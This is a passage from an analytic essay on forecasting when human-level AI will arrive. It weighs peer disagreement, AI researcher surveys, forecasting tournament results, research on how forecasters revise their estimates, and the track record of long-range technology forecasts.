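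In a later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), Kelly accepted that other people's opinions are evidence too, and that enough peers who independently reach the same conclusion can swamp the original evidence. A forecaster who wants to stand by her own reading of the evidence therefore still needs a reason to think the field is less independent, or less well informed, than its size suggests.

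Elga's view, however, gives her more room to keep her forecast than the horse race implies. He points out that people who disagree about a contentious question such as abortion usually disagree about many related questions too, so neither would have counted the other as a peer. Likewise, someone who expects human-level AI soon may also disagree with her critics about whether computers are already fast enough and how much learning algorithms can still improve. But anyone with unusual enough opinions, including a crank, could discount critics this way. Christensen's requirement is a useful restraint, since she would need reasons to discount the critics that do not depend on her being right about AI. She could ask whether they had studied when human-level AI might arrive, or how they had done on questions with known answers.

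### How much the AI field had thought about dates

According to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Donald Michie polled participants in a London lecture series in 1972, and most thought something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. They were right, and a lone optimist at the time who predicted it would arrive before 2022 would have done better to listen to them.

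Later pollsters had trouble deciding who counted as an expert in the field. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) pointed out that only 29 of their 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, while 72 had attended a conference on AGI. People who choose to work on AGI may have expected it to arrive early even before they looked at any evidence. In *Ingroup deference*, a discussion on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter argued that an outsider who learns that a group's beliefs were unusual from the beginning should move back towards everyone else's view. Another replied that if the group's unusual beliefs have since done well, the outsider should move towards the group. If most of a forecaster's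 supporters joined her because they already agreed with her, she should not count their agreement as independent confirmation.

The largest polls avoid this problem by contacting everyone who recently published at leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In summer 2022, 738 researchers took part, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. In October 2023, 2,778 took part, and the 50% date moved to 2047. A 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), had also put the date at 2060.

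| Year of poll | Who answered | 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Participants in a lecture series | 2022 or later (majority view) |
| 2012–13 | 170 people, many from an AGI conference | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences | 2061 |
| 2019 | Authors at the same two conferences | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences | 2060 |
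| 2023 | 2,778 authors at six venues | 2047 |

The field's forecast barely changed from 2016 to 2022, though the definitions differ somewhat between polls. Its date then moved 13 years closer in about fourteen months, during which ChatGPT was launched. The 2023 poll covered more venues, but that doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the original two conferences had views very similar to everyone else's. Anyone who adopted the field's date in 2022 would have seen the field abandon it the following year.

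Respondents' answers also depended heavily on how Grace and colleagues put the question. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116. A forecaster who was then saying 2029 disagreed with the field by 18 years on the task wording and by 87 on the occupation wording. The form of the answer mattered too. Respondents who named the year by which they would give a 50% chance put human-level machines 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied a wait of 34 years. This gap was larger than the whole shift from 2022 to 2023, although the shift was statistically significant among people who answered by naming a year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, adds that turning the answers into a single curve requires several judgement calls.

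Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Grace and colleagues mention this as a reassuring sign that enthusiasts had not dominated the sample, but it also means that most respondents were experts on AI who had not studied its timing. A lone forecaster who had spent years on the question could reasonably decline to treat each of them as her equal at forecasting dates, even if many knew more than she did about the technology. But she couldn't reasonably ignore them. Grace and colleagues also describe them as among the people best placed to make an educated guess, and an average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate.

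In October 2025, AI Impacts' *FAQ* on this survey series still listed the 2024 results as coming soon. In a different poll of AI researchers, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development. Although that question was about policy, the result suggests that concern about advanced AI is no longer an eccentric position among researchers.

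### The 2022 tournament

Surveys show what experts believe, but we can judge how accurate those beliefs were only once we know the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a season of the Good Judgment Project, an earlier tournament on world politics. The organisers asked 172 questions and gave participants incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

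By 2025, 38 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
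| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The outcomes surprised both groups, but the superforecasters more. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' picture of AI progress. That figure is much too high, because fast progress in language models drove all four results. If they are one surprise counted four times, the true ratio is closer to that of a single row, between 2 and 4.

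Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and neither group beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So the tournament doesn't support a general rule that specialists, or cautious people, underestimate new technology.

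Other scored forecasts of AI are similarly mixed. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found that Metaculus forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and the number of publications. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the company heads expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

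The field's errors on benchmarks are a good reason to trust its AGI dates less, but only a weak reason to trust anyone else's, including those of people who predicted early AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on long-run risks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later did about equally well on one year of forecasts. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but give AGI dates decades apart because they disagree about how much those scores matter.

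A forecaster who dismissed the superforecasters in 2022 could have cited the effect of question wording, which had already shown up in the 2016 survey, but not an Olympiad result from 2025. The later scores are relevant to how much anyone should defer to these groups from now on.

### What the institute's expert panel expects now

The institute has since started a monthly survey, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. It began with 339 experts, who spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early questionnaires and explained their answers in writing. That is far more attention than most surveys get, so the panel is closer to a group of informed peers.

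The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the most recent AGI forecasts, collected in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree such a system exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

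The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Multiplying 80% by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' 25% conditional chance of 2039 or earlier comes to about 20% overall. Someone who gives even odds of AGI by 2028 disagrees sharply with this panel if she means the same thing by AGI, and perhaps much less if she uses an easier standard.

Over nine months the panel as a whole raised its estimate of AI's importance, but most individuals moved little. The institute had asked panelists to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

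The panel's short-term forecasts already look too low. In the same round, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and before it closed METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes an earlier round, in which the median expert expected 33% accuracy on a hard coding benchmark by the end of 2030. Soon afterwards, an OpenAI model scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's questions, though later sets may prove harder. A careful panel is still better evidence than ridicule, but when it repeatedly underestimates near-term progress, a forecaster with an earlier date has some reason to give its long-range median less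 than full weight.

### Reputation and slow updating

The discussion so far has assumed that people say what they believe, but Christiano (2018), in *Epistemic incentives and sluggish updating*, explains why they may not. Suppose Bob said in January that there was a 75% chance of a recession, but by February he believes the chance is 50%. If he admits this, he gets no credit if the recession happens. If he stays at 75%, he still has a 50% chance of looking clever. If people judge him on both months' forecasts, his best strategy may be to say 70% and come down slowly. Christiano suspects that this usually happens through unconscious bias rather than a deliberate plan to mislead.

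An observer who sees Bob go from 75% to 70% should guess that his real estimate is below 70%. But slow steps in one direction do not prove dishonesty, since Lewis's examples showed that an honest forecast can drift the same way.

Christiano himself warned that if people are punished for updating slowly, the sensible response may be to stop updating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in a reply and was more pessimistic. He argued that people already lose by admitting a change of mind, and extra criticism for small changes would give them even more reason to keep quiet. He thought that someone who cares only about how others judge him would avoid clear statements and hope that nobody had kept a record of his earlier ones.

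A better remedy is to score a standing forecast as though its author repeated it every day. If Bob believes 50% but leaves 75% in place, his expected Brier score for that day is 0.625, against 0.5 if he reported 50%. His February forecast can't change his January score, so he has no reason to protect it. This works poorly for a forecast about 2050, because Bob may have retired before anyone can calculate the score. Asking him to explain his reasoning helps sooner, since other people can judge it without waiting for the outcome.

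Economists have modelled these pressures formally, with differing results. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein show that managers may copy one another because being wrong alone damages a reputation more than being wrong with everyone else. Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole, in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), model people who want to look like fast learners. These people overreact to news early in their careers and underreact later, because changing course would reveal that their earlier decisions were mistaken. In Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen's *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), forecasters who want to seem well informed stay close to what everyone already believes, while those competing for a single prize exaggerate how far they differ from the others.

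Someone famous for an early AGI date is in something like that single-prize contest. If AGI arrives by her date, she will be one of the few people who predicted it, but if she moves to the consensus date, no one will remember her forecast. A young researcher who privately holds a similar view has the opposite incentive and may keep quiet or join in the ridicule. The lone forecaster and the field may therefore disagree less in private than in public, and the field's agreement may reflect fewer independent judgements than it seems to.

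Forecasters can have reasons other than reputation for sticking to a forecast. Giacomini, Skreta and Turen (2022) studied how professional inflation forecasters revise their forecasts and disagree with each other. In ordinary years, Bayesian updating fitted their behaviour well, with each forecaster trusting their own model heavily. In a crisis, they lost that trust and changed approach. A forecaster who keeps the same date for ten years may likewise just trust her model, but an observer who sees only the date can't tell whether the reason is trust or pride.

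### Why a group may need stubborn members

A separate defence of stubbornness is that it helps other people. The philosopher Kevin Zollman developed this defence in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), using the history of stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in stomach biopsies from more than a thousand patients, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived the idea, which turned out to be right for most ulcers.

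In Zollman's model, a group of scientists repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which works better. Each uses the method that currently looks best, then updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If everyone hears everything, a few unlucky early results can persuade the whole group to drop the better method, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that the group does better if its members share less information or start with beliefs extreme enough that early results don't shift them. With both, though, members can keep disagreeing indefinitely, and the group fails to settle on the better method. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed, in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), that sharing less helps only in a narrow range of cases, where the problem is hard and the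 two methods are difficult to tell apart.

The argument supports continuing to work on an unpopular idea, but not having a high credence in it. Suppose a hundred researchers are pursuing the standard approach to a problem, and one more would raise its chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody is pursuing a rival approach, which has a 10% chance of being correct. If it is correct, one researcher has a 20% chance of showing that it works. By joining the rival approach, she raises its chance of success by 2 percentage points, twenty times what she would add to the standard one, even though she believes the rival is probably wrong.

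In Zollman's model, the stubborn scientists actually hold extreme beliefs, and the group may benefit even when those beliefs are badly calibrated. Someone deciding whether to retrain for a new career, or how soon a government needs a law, needs to know if a forecaster believes the probability is 10%. They get no similar benefit if she says 90% to keep her own spirits up.

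## How accurate forecasters revise, and what carries over to decades

The Good Judgment Project, where most superforecasters earned their title, recorded and dated every probability that participants entered between 2011 and 2015, so researchers can check whether people who revised in a particular way were also more accurate. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison for 515 people and 481 questions about world politics over four seasons. The median question stayed open for 81 days.

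These participants worked alone and could change a forecast on any day before the question closed. The organisers scored each participant's current forecast every day, so an outdated forecast kept hurting their score until they revised it. A leaderboard showed the top fifty people, but participants received gift cards for taking part, regardless of accuracy.

### Small, frequent steps

Atanasov and colleagues measured how often people revised their forecasts, how far they moved, and how often they confirmed a forecast by re-entering the same number. In their example, a forecaster gives a 25% chance that Bashar al-Assad will stop being president of Syria by a certain date. She later enters 25% again, then moves up to 45% and down to 9%. Her frequency is 3, because she gave three different forecasts. Her average step is 28 percentage points, and one of her four entries was a confirmation. If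 she had entered 25% and never come back, she would have had a low frequency and no confirmations.

Someone can look like a good reviser on a question just because events went her way. To guard against this, the researchers randomly split each person's questions into two halves, measured her habits on one half and used them to predict her accuracy on the other. They repeated this with 50 splits. The habits were very stable. How often people revised their forecasts on one half correlated at 0.98 with how often they did so on the other, compared with 0.75 for accuracy.

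The average participant made only 2.0 forecasts per question, an opening forecast and one revision, and moved by 20 points at a time. The researchers divided people at the median for frequency and again at the median for step size, which gave four groups:

| Habit on one half of the questions | Brier score on the other half | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent steps | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |
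| Large, frequent steps | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small, infrequent steps | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large, infrequent steps | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |

Discrimination measures how well a forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't, and higher is better. Differences in discrimination account for most of the gap between the top and bottom rows. The people who revised in small, frequent steps had a better idea of what was going to happen, as well as being more careful about assigning probabilities.

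How often people revise and how much they change each time seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small revisions were already more accurate on their first forecast, so they had less to correct. They also scored higher on tests of abstract reasoning, but they didn't read more news through the site. Frequent revisers started out no more accurate than anyone else but ended up much more accurate. They clicked on more news links, knew more about politics and scored higher on open-mindedness.

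When a forecast has hardly moved, an observer needs to know how often the forecaster reconsidered it. A forecaster who checks the evidence every month and moves the forecast only two points may have started with a good estimate, but the same steadiness is not evidence of a good estimate if the forecaster hasn't checked for five years.

The researchers also looked at 175 superforecasters, who averaged 5.1 forecasts per question and 11 points per revision. They were trained and worked in teams, so their way of revising may not explain why they did better than people working alone. Within this group, those who revised in smaller steps still tended to score better. The link between revising more often and scoring better was about a third weaker and no longer statistically significant, perhaps because a sixth revision adds less than a second.

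### Confirming an old forecast

Repeating the same date in interviews year after year is similar to confirming a forecast, which was associated with slightly worse accuracy in the tournament. Atanasov and colleagues predicted that an otherwise average forecaster would have a Brier score of 0.35 if 1% of her entries were confirmations and 0.37 if 37% were (higher scores are worse). The predicted score rose more with the size of revisions, from 0.33 for steps of 10 points to 0.39 for steps of 31.

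The effect of confirming appeared only when the researchers compared people who revised equally often and by similar amounts. Without that adjustment, confirming had almost no correlation with accuracy, because people who confirmed a lot also tended to revise a lot, which improved their accuracy. Among superforecasters, the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

The researchers found almost no relationship between how often people confirmed a forecast and how small their revisions were, and concluded that these are different kinds of habit. If people usually confirmed for the innocent reason that good and bad news had cancelled out, those who revised in small steps should have confirmed more often, since a confirmation would be a very small step rounded to zero. A repeated number is therefore not enough to show that its author weighed the news and found it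 balanced.

This effect is a reason to ask someone who restates a forecast what she looked at first, but it is too small to justify rating her lower for the restatement alone.

### Why taking smaller steps on purpose doesn't help

The small revisions in the table were mostly a sign of a good first forecast, so forecasters can't get the same benefit just by revising less. Atanasov and colleagues tested the effect of revision size by recalculating each person's last forecast on every question as if all their revisions had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made Brier scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved scores by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones, while no change helped the other 10%.

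She may be able to get it by improving the first forecast. The project randomly assigned about half of its participants to an hour of training. The training taught them to start from base rates, combine several sources and update on new information, but did not tell them to take small steps. Trained participants still made revisions that were 12% smaller, and the researchers estimate that these smaller steps accounted for 29% of the training's effect on accuracy.

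In the simulation, most people would have gained from larger revisions, which seems to conflict with another result in the same paper. The researchers applied Augenblick and Rabin's rule that belief movement should, on average, equal the uncertainty a forecaster starts with. By this rule, most people had moved too much. The excess averaged 0.074 for those who took large steps and 0.006 for those who took small ones.

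Part of the answer is that the simulation scored only the last forecast, whereas the movement test counts the whole path. Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 80%, down to 40% and up to 70%, and then the event happens. Including the final jump to 100%, her movement is 0.43, well above the expected 0.25, so by that test she moved too much. Yet if every revision had been 30% larger, she would have finished at 76% instead of 70%, and her last forecast would have scored better.

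Overconfident first forecasts can also produce too much movement. A forecaster might give a 5% probability to events that happen 20% of the time and never revise it before the answer is known. Her average movement would be 0.2 × 0.95² + 0.8 × 0.05², or about 0.18. Under the rule, forecasts that start at 5% should average less than 0.05. So a forecaster can fail a test for excess movement by holding an extreme probability until the end, without overreacting to any news.

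### Weak news and strong news

People may also react too much to some news and too little to the rest. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) argue in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that this depends largely on the strength of the evidence, with people overreacting to weak evidence and underreacting to strong evidence.

In their main experiment, a computer picked either a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck contained. They saw one card and estimated the probability that it came from the green deck. For example, if 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple deck were diamonds, a diamond should have raised their estimate for green from 50% to 60%. The 500 participants saw cards that gave 16 different strengths of evidence, from almost uninformative to nearly decisive.

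People revised too much when the correct probability was below 60% and too little when it was above about 67%. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. Augenblick and colleagues estimate that overreaction changes to underreaction at 64%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If S is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people on average behaved as if it were 0.88 × S^0.76.

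That formula gives the typical revision by someone who starts at 50%. The last column below shows how much worse her expected Brier score would be if she ignored the evidence and stayed at 50%.

| Likelihood ratio of the news | Correct new credence | Typical new credence | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 52.4% | 53.7% | 0.001 |
| 1.8 | 64% | 64% | 0.04 |
| 5 | 83% | 78% | 0.22 |
| 20 | 95% | 88% | 0.41 |

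A forecaster can skip one day's news with almost no loss of accuracy. Ignoring a breakthrough with a likelihood ratio of 20 hurts her accuracy about 360 times as much as ignoring a story with a ratio of 1.1. People already tend to underreact to strong evidence, which is their more serious mistake, and a general policy of not reacting to news makes it worse.

Skipping the daily news is also less safe than the top row suggests, because small items can add up. Thirty independent stories with a ratio of 1.1, pointing the same way, have a combined ratio of about 17, nearly as strong as the breakthrough. If half of them point the other way, they cancel out, and a forecaster who reacted to each one would have swung back and forth with no net change. She can avoid both problems by reviewing the stories together every few months. But people whom Augenblick and colleagues showed three cards at once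 gave too little weight to the number of cards. At each review, she should therefore estimate a ratio for every story and multiply the ratios instead of relying on her overall impression.

When participants could pay to see cards, they also bought too many that gave weak evidence and too few that gave strong evidence. A technology forecaster who reads every product announcement but never looks for the one experiment that could prove her model wrong may be making the same mistake.

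Because the card experiment was artificial and its stakes were low, Augenblick and colleagues also examined more than 20,000 sporting events on a betting market and 955 expiry dates for options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far away and too little when it was close. News usually provides little information about a distant outcome, and traders reacted as if it provided more. Prices also depend on traders' attitudes to risk, so they do not measure beliefs directly, but the pattern fits the experiment.

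Other experiments suggest that how much people revise also depends on the type of question. In *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, Fan, Liang and Peng (2022) gave people the same information and asked them either to infer a hidden state or to predict a future outcome. People underreacted when inferring and overreacted when predicting. A forecaster who sees an impressive AI demonstration might therefore move her predicted arrival date too far while changing her account of how the technology works too little.

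This is harder to apply to real news than to cards, because the likelihood ratio of a news event isn't known. A forecaster with a bad model may dismiss a breakthrough as a minor product launch. She can reduce that risk by using checkpoints to decide in advance which events would count as strong evidence.

### From 81 days to twenty years

Tournament participants revised their forecasts about once per question, and superforecasters about four times. If superforecasters kept up that pace on a twenty-year question, they would revise their forecast more than 350 times. But the right pace depends on how quickly information arrives, and very little may arrive in a month on a twenty-year question.

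Expected total movement is 0.25 for any forecast that starts at 50% and eventually gets an answer, whether that takes 81 days or twenty years. As a rough guide, if the information arrives evenly, the 81-day forecast should move by nearly 15 points in a typical week, and the twenty-year forecast by about 1.5 points in a week, 3 in a month and 11 in a year. One revision a year of the average size superforecasters made would therefore account for almost all the movement expected over two decades.

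This makes some decisions to leave a forecast unchanged look more reasonable. Suppose a forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, currently says 50%, and those changes follow a bell curve. After a month, she should still say 50% nearly nine times out of ten. After a year, she should still say it only about one time in three.

Information about a new technology probably arrives less evenly than this. Suppose four fifths of the expected movement comes in the last five years. The forecast should still move by about 6 points in each of the first fifteen years, after which it has less than a one-in-five chance of being within 5 points of where it began. Even then, someone who gives the same probability for fifteen years should usually be able to point to large pieces of evidence that cancelled out. Long flat stretches would be more common if nearly all the information came from a few rare breakthroughs.

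Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where a few highly informative events settle most of the question, as in clinical drug trials, and this may include some technologies. About 73% of the tournament questions they could classify had a deadline and ended with no change from the status quo, such as a president staying in office. On those questions, forecasters who revised in small steps were clearly more accurate. On the rest, the link was much weaker and not statistically significant, though far fewer people had answered enough of them to be included. The evidence for small steps is therefore weakest for predictions of change, such as the arrival of a new technology.

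### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

Very few researchers have scored probability forecasts over decades. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. The participants, 13 in 1988 and 34 in 1997, judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 participants also judged how likely various national borders were to change.

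The scores below are double those in the paper, to match the 0-to-2 Brier scale used here. Of the two simple rules at the bottom, one gave every country the frequency that the researchers later observed, and the other always predicted no change.

| Forecaster or rule | Nuclear: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders: 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
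| Other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Observed frequency | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| No change | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.46 |

The nuclear specialists' forecasts were still useful after 25 years. On average, they had given a probability of 72% to cases where a country declared itself a nuclear power and 9% to cases where it did not. They beat the observed-frequency rule even though the rule used information that nobody had in 1997. Specialists in border disputes, however, did no better than other forecasters, and their advantage over the same rule was small by 25 years. Expertise helped only where the subject was fairly predictable.

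A forecast can last when it relies on slow-moving facts, such as which states have weapons programmes and feel threatened. In 1997, one specialist used such facts to argue that many states could build a nuclear bomb but that strong forces deterred them. The specialist was most worried about South Asia and North Korea, writing that India and Pakistan were "on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

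But Tetlock and colleagues can't tell us whether holding such a forecast is better than revising it, because each participant forecast only once. They also chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and most participants spent only about an hour on the nuclear questions. Nuclear weapons already existed in 1988, so the forecasters had to judge which countries would acquire them. Someone forecasting AGI has to judge when people will build something for the first time, which may be much harder. Even the best of these forecasts had an obvious time for revision. A specialist who gave Pakistan 70% in 1997, for example, had no reason to keep that number after its nuclear tests in 1998.

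Long forecasts can also go wrong before any news arrives. If an event has a 10% chance of happening in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most participants whose five-year estimates were 10% or more gave 25-year estimates lower than this calculation implied, as if they had stayed too close to their first figure. The nuclear specialists' estimates were closest to the calculated values. A forecaster who says 10% by 2030 and 15% by 2050 should explain why she expects the risk to fall so much after 2030.

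These specialists scored better partly because there was no nuclear war. In 1997, they gave a 5% chance of one within ten years, while the others gave 13%. Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking. On the doubled scale, the specialists would have scored worse, at about 1.7 compared with 1.5 for the others. Nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war, so one quarter-century without it is limited evidence that 5% was the better estimate.

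The researchers also found that averaging several people's forecasts helped most for forecasts 25 years ahead. This suggests that one person's long-range forecast contains a lot of random error, and that a lone forecaster would usually be more accurate after moving partway towards the average of other informed forecasts.

### How economists revise their ten-year forecasts

Economists regularly revise long-range forecasts, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to test those revisions. In *Overreaction and Forecast Horizon*, Halperin and Mazlish (2025) studied average professional forecasts of economic growth, inflation, consumption and investment in 89 countries, some going back to 1989. The forecasters gave predictions two to four times a year, for up to ten years ahead.

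Halperin and Mazlish checked whether forecasters' latest revision predicted the error that remained. If growth tends to come in even higher after forecasters raise a growth forecast, they revised too little, and if it tends to come in below the new forecast, they revised too much. Forecasters revised too little for the current year and too much for two or more years ahead, most of all at six to ten years. At that range, an upward revision of one standard deviation left the forecast too high by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

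Forecasters could have used this pattern to reduce their errors. When Halperin and Mazlish corrected the forecasts using only data available at the time, squared errors fell by about 2% for the current year and 22% for six to ten years ahead. Their results may also explain why the tournament participants, whose questions lasted a few months, tended to revise too little. They suggest that longer forecasts depend more on weak and noisy evidence, which is the kind people overreact to in the card experiment.

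In *Overreaction in Expectations*, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues found a similar effect in a randomised experiment. Participants predicted future values of a series of numbers and reacted too strongly to the latest number, especially when predicting further ahead. They also overreacted more when high or low values in the series tended to fade quickly.

That last result limits how far the lesson applies to technology. A country's growth rate often returns to normal after a good or bad year, so one year's growth is usually a poor reason to change a ten-year estimate. Technical progress mostly accumulates. Once researchers solve a problem, they don't have to solve it again, so a forecaster who had counted it as ten years of work should bring her date forward permanently. But a burst of investment or public excitement can fade like an economic boom, so it gives her much less reason to move a date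 ten years away.

Nobody can yet run Halperin and Mazlish's test on forecasts of human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has been recording experts' revisions since 2025, but the test also needs the outcomes.

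## What the records of technology forecasters show

Many forecasts about other technologies have passed their target dates, and a few researchers have checked how they turned out. The hit rates they report for forecasts more than ten years ahead range from 14% to about 80%, so they don't provide a clear base rate for judging a forecast that someone has refused to update.

### Why the base rates disagree

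The lowest figure comes from *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues. They found that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. Each forecast named a year for some technical event and counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year. A forecast made in 2000 for 2020 therefore succeeded if the event happened between 2014 and 2026. Fye and colleagues dropped forecasts of more than twenty years as outliers, so the 14% figure is weak evidence of how often those succeed.

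Richard Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication proved correct, compared with less than about 50% in other fields.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, also reported a high average score, 0.76, for 81 predictions about land warfare in 2020. The two work at the US Army Research Laboratory and took the predictions from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller. Ten senior army scientists graded the predictions in their own fields, giving 637 grades in all, and could award partial credit. They counted a technology as having arrived if any country had built and tested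 a complete system, put one on sale or used one even experimentally.

| Study | What people had predicted | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | The year of a technical event, 11 or more years ahead | The event happened near that year | 14% |
| Albright | 100 innovations by 2000 | The innovation had arrived | About 80% in computing and communication, under 50% elsewhere |
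| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies by 2020 | A working system existed somewhere, with partial credit | 76% |

Much of the gap comes from how the studies treat dates. Suppose a forecaster said in 2000 that armies would have robot scout vehicles by 2020. If the first one appeared in 2008, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, while Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure because the vehicle came too early. If it appeared in 2024, Kott and Perconti would count a failure, and Fye and colleagues a success. Someone who predicts that a machine will arrive *in* a certain year should therefore expect a record more like the one Fye and colleagues found, while someone who predicts only that it will arrive *by* then can hope for a better one.

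The statements also differed in difficulty. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible if the research goes well" became "will", which made some forecasts harder to satisfy. Others were easy to satisfy. A 1996 report, for example, predicted that a cruise missile would be stealthy, although the US Air Force had put a stealthy one into service several years earlier. Kott and Perconti also note that they did not count the technologies that arrived without anyone on their list predicting them.

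The result also depends on the measure. The hit rate is 81% if a statement counts as correct when it scored at least 0.5. It rises to 89% if a statement counts as correct when it pointed towards a line of research that still looked promising, but that standard can count a forecast of a weapon as correct even if nobody has managed to build the weapon.

Most of these studies don't compare the forecasters with someone who knew nothing. Parente and Anderson-Parente's *A Case Study of Long-Term Delphi Accuracy* (2011) comes closer. It examines 18 scenarios for mental health care from 1981, of which the forecasters had expected only nine to happen within thirty years. They were right about 13 of the 18, or 72%. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasters probably knew something, though 72% is less impressive than it sounds.

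The most consistent finding is that forecasts about information technology did better than others. Kott and Perconti found an average score of 0.87 for sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare, and 0.65 for weapons, armour and vehicles. Category scores ranged from 0.50 (weapons for hitting visible targets) to 0.95 (sensing). The difference between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, though the odds depend on how one treats statements that scored exactly 0.5. Albright had seen the same pattern in the 1967 list. He suggested that computers and communication equipment were already steadily becoming more capable and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend.

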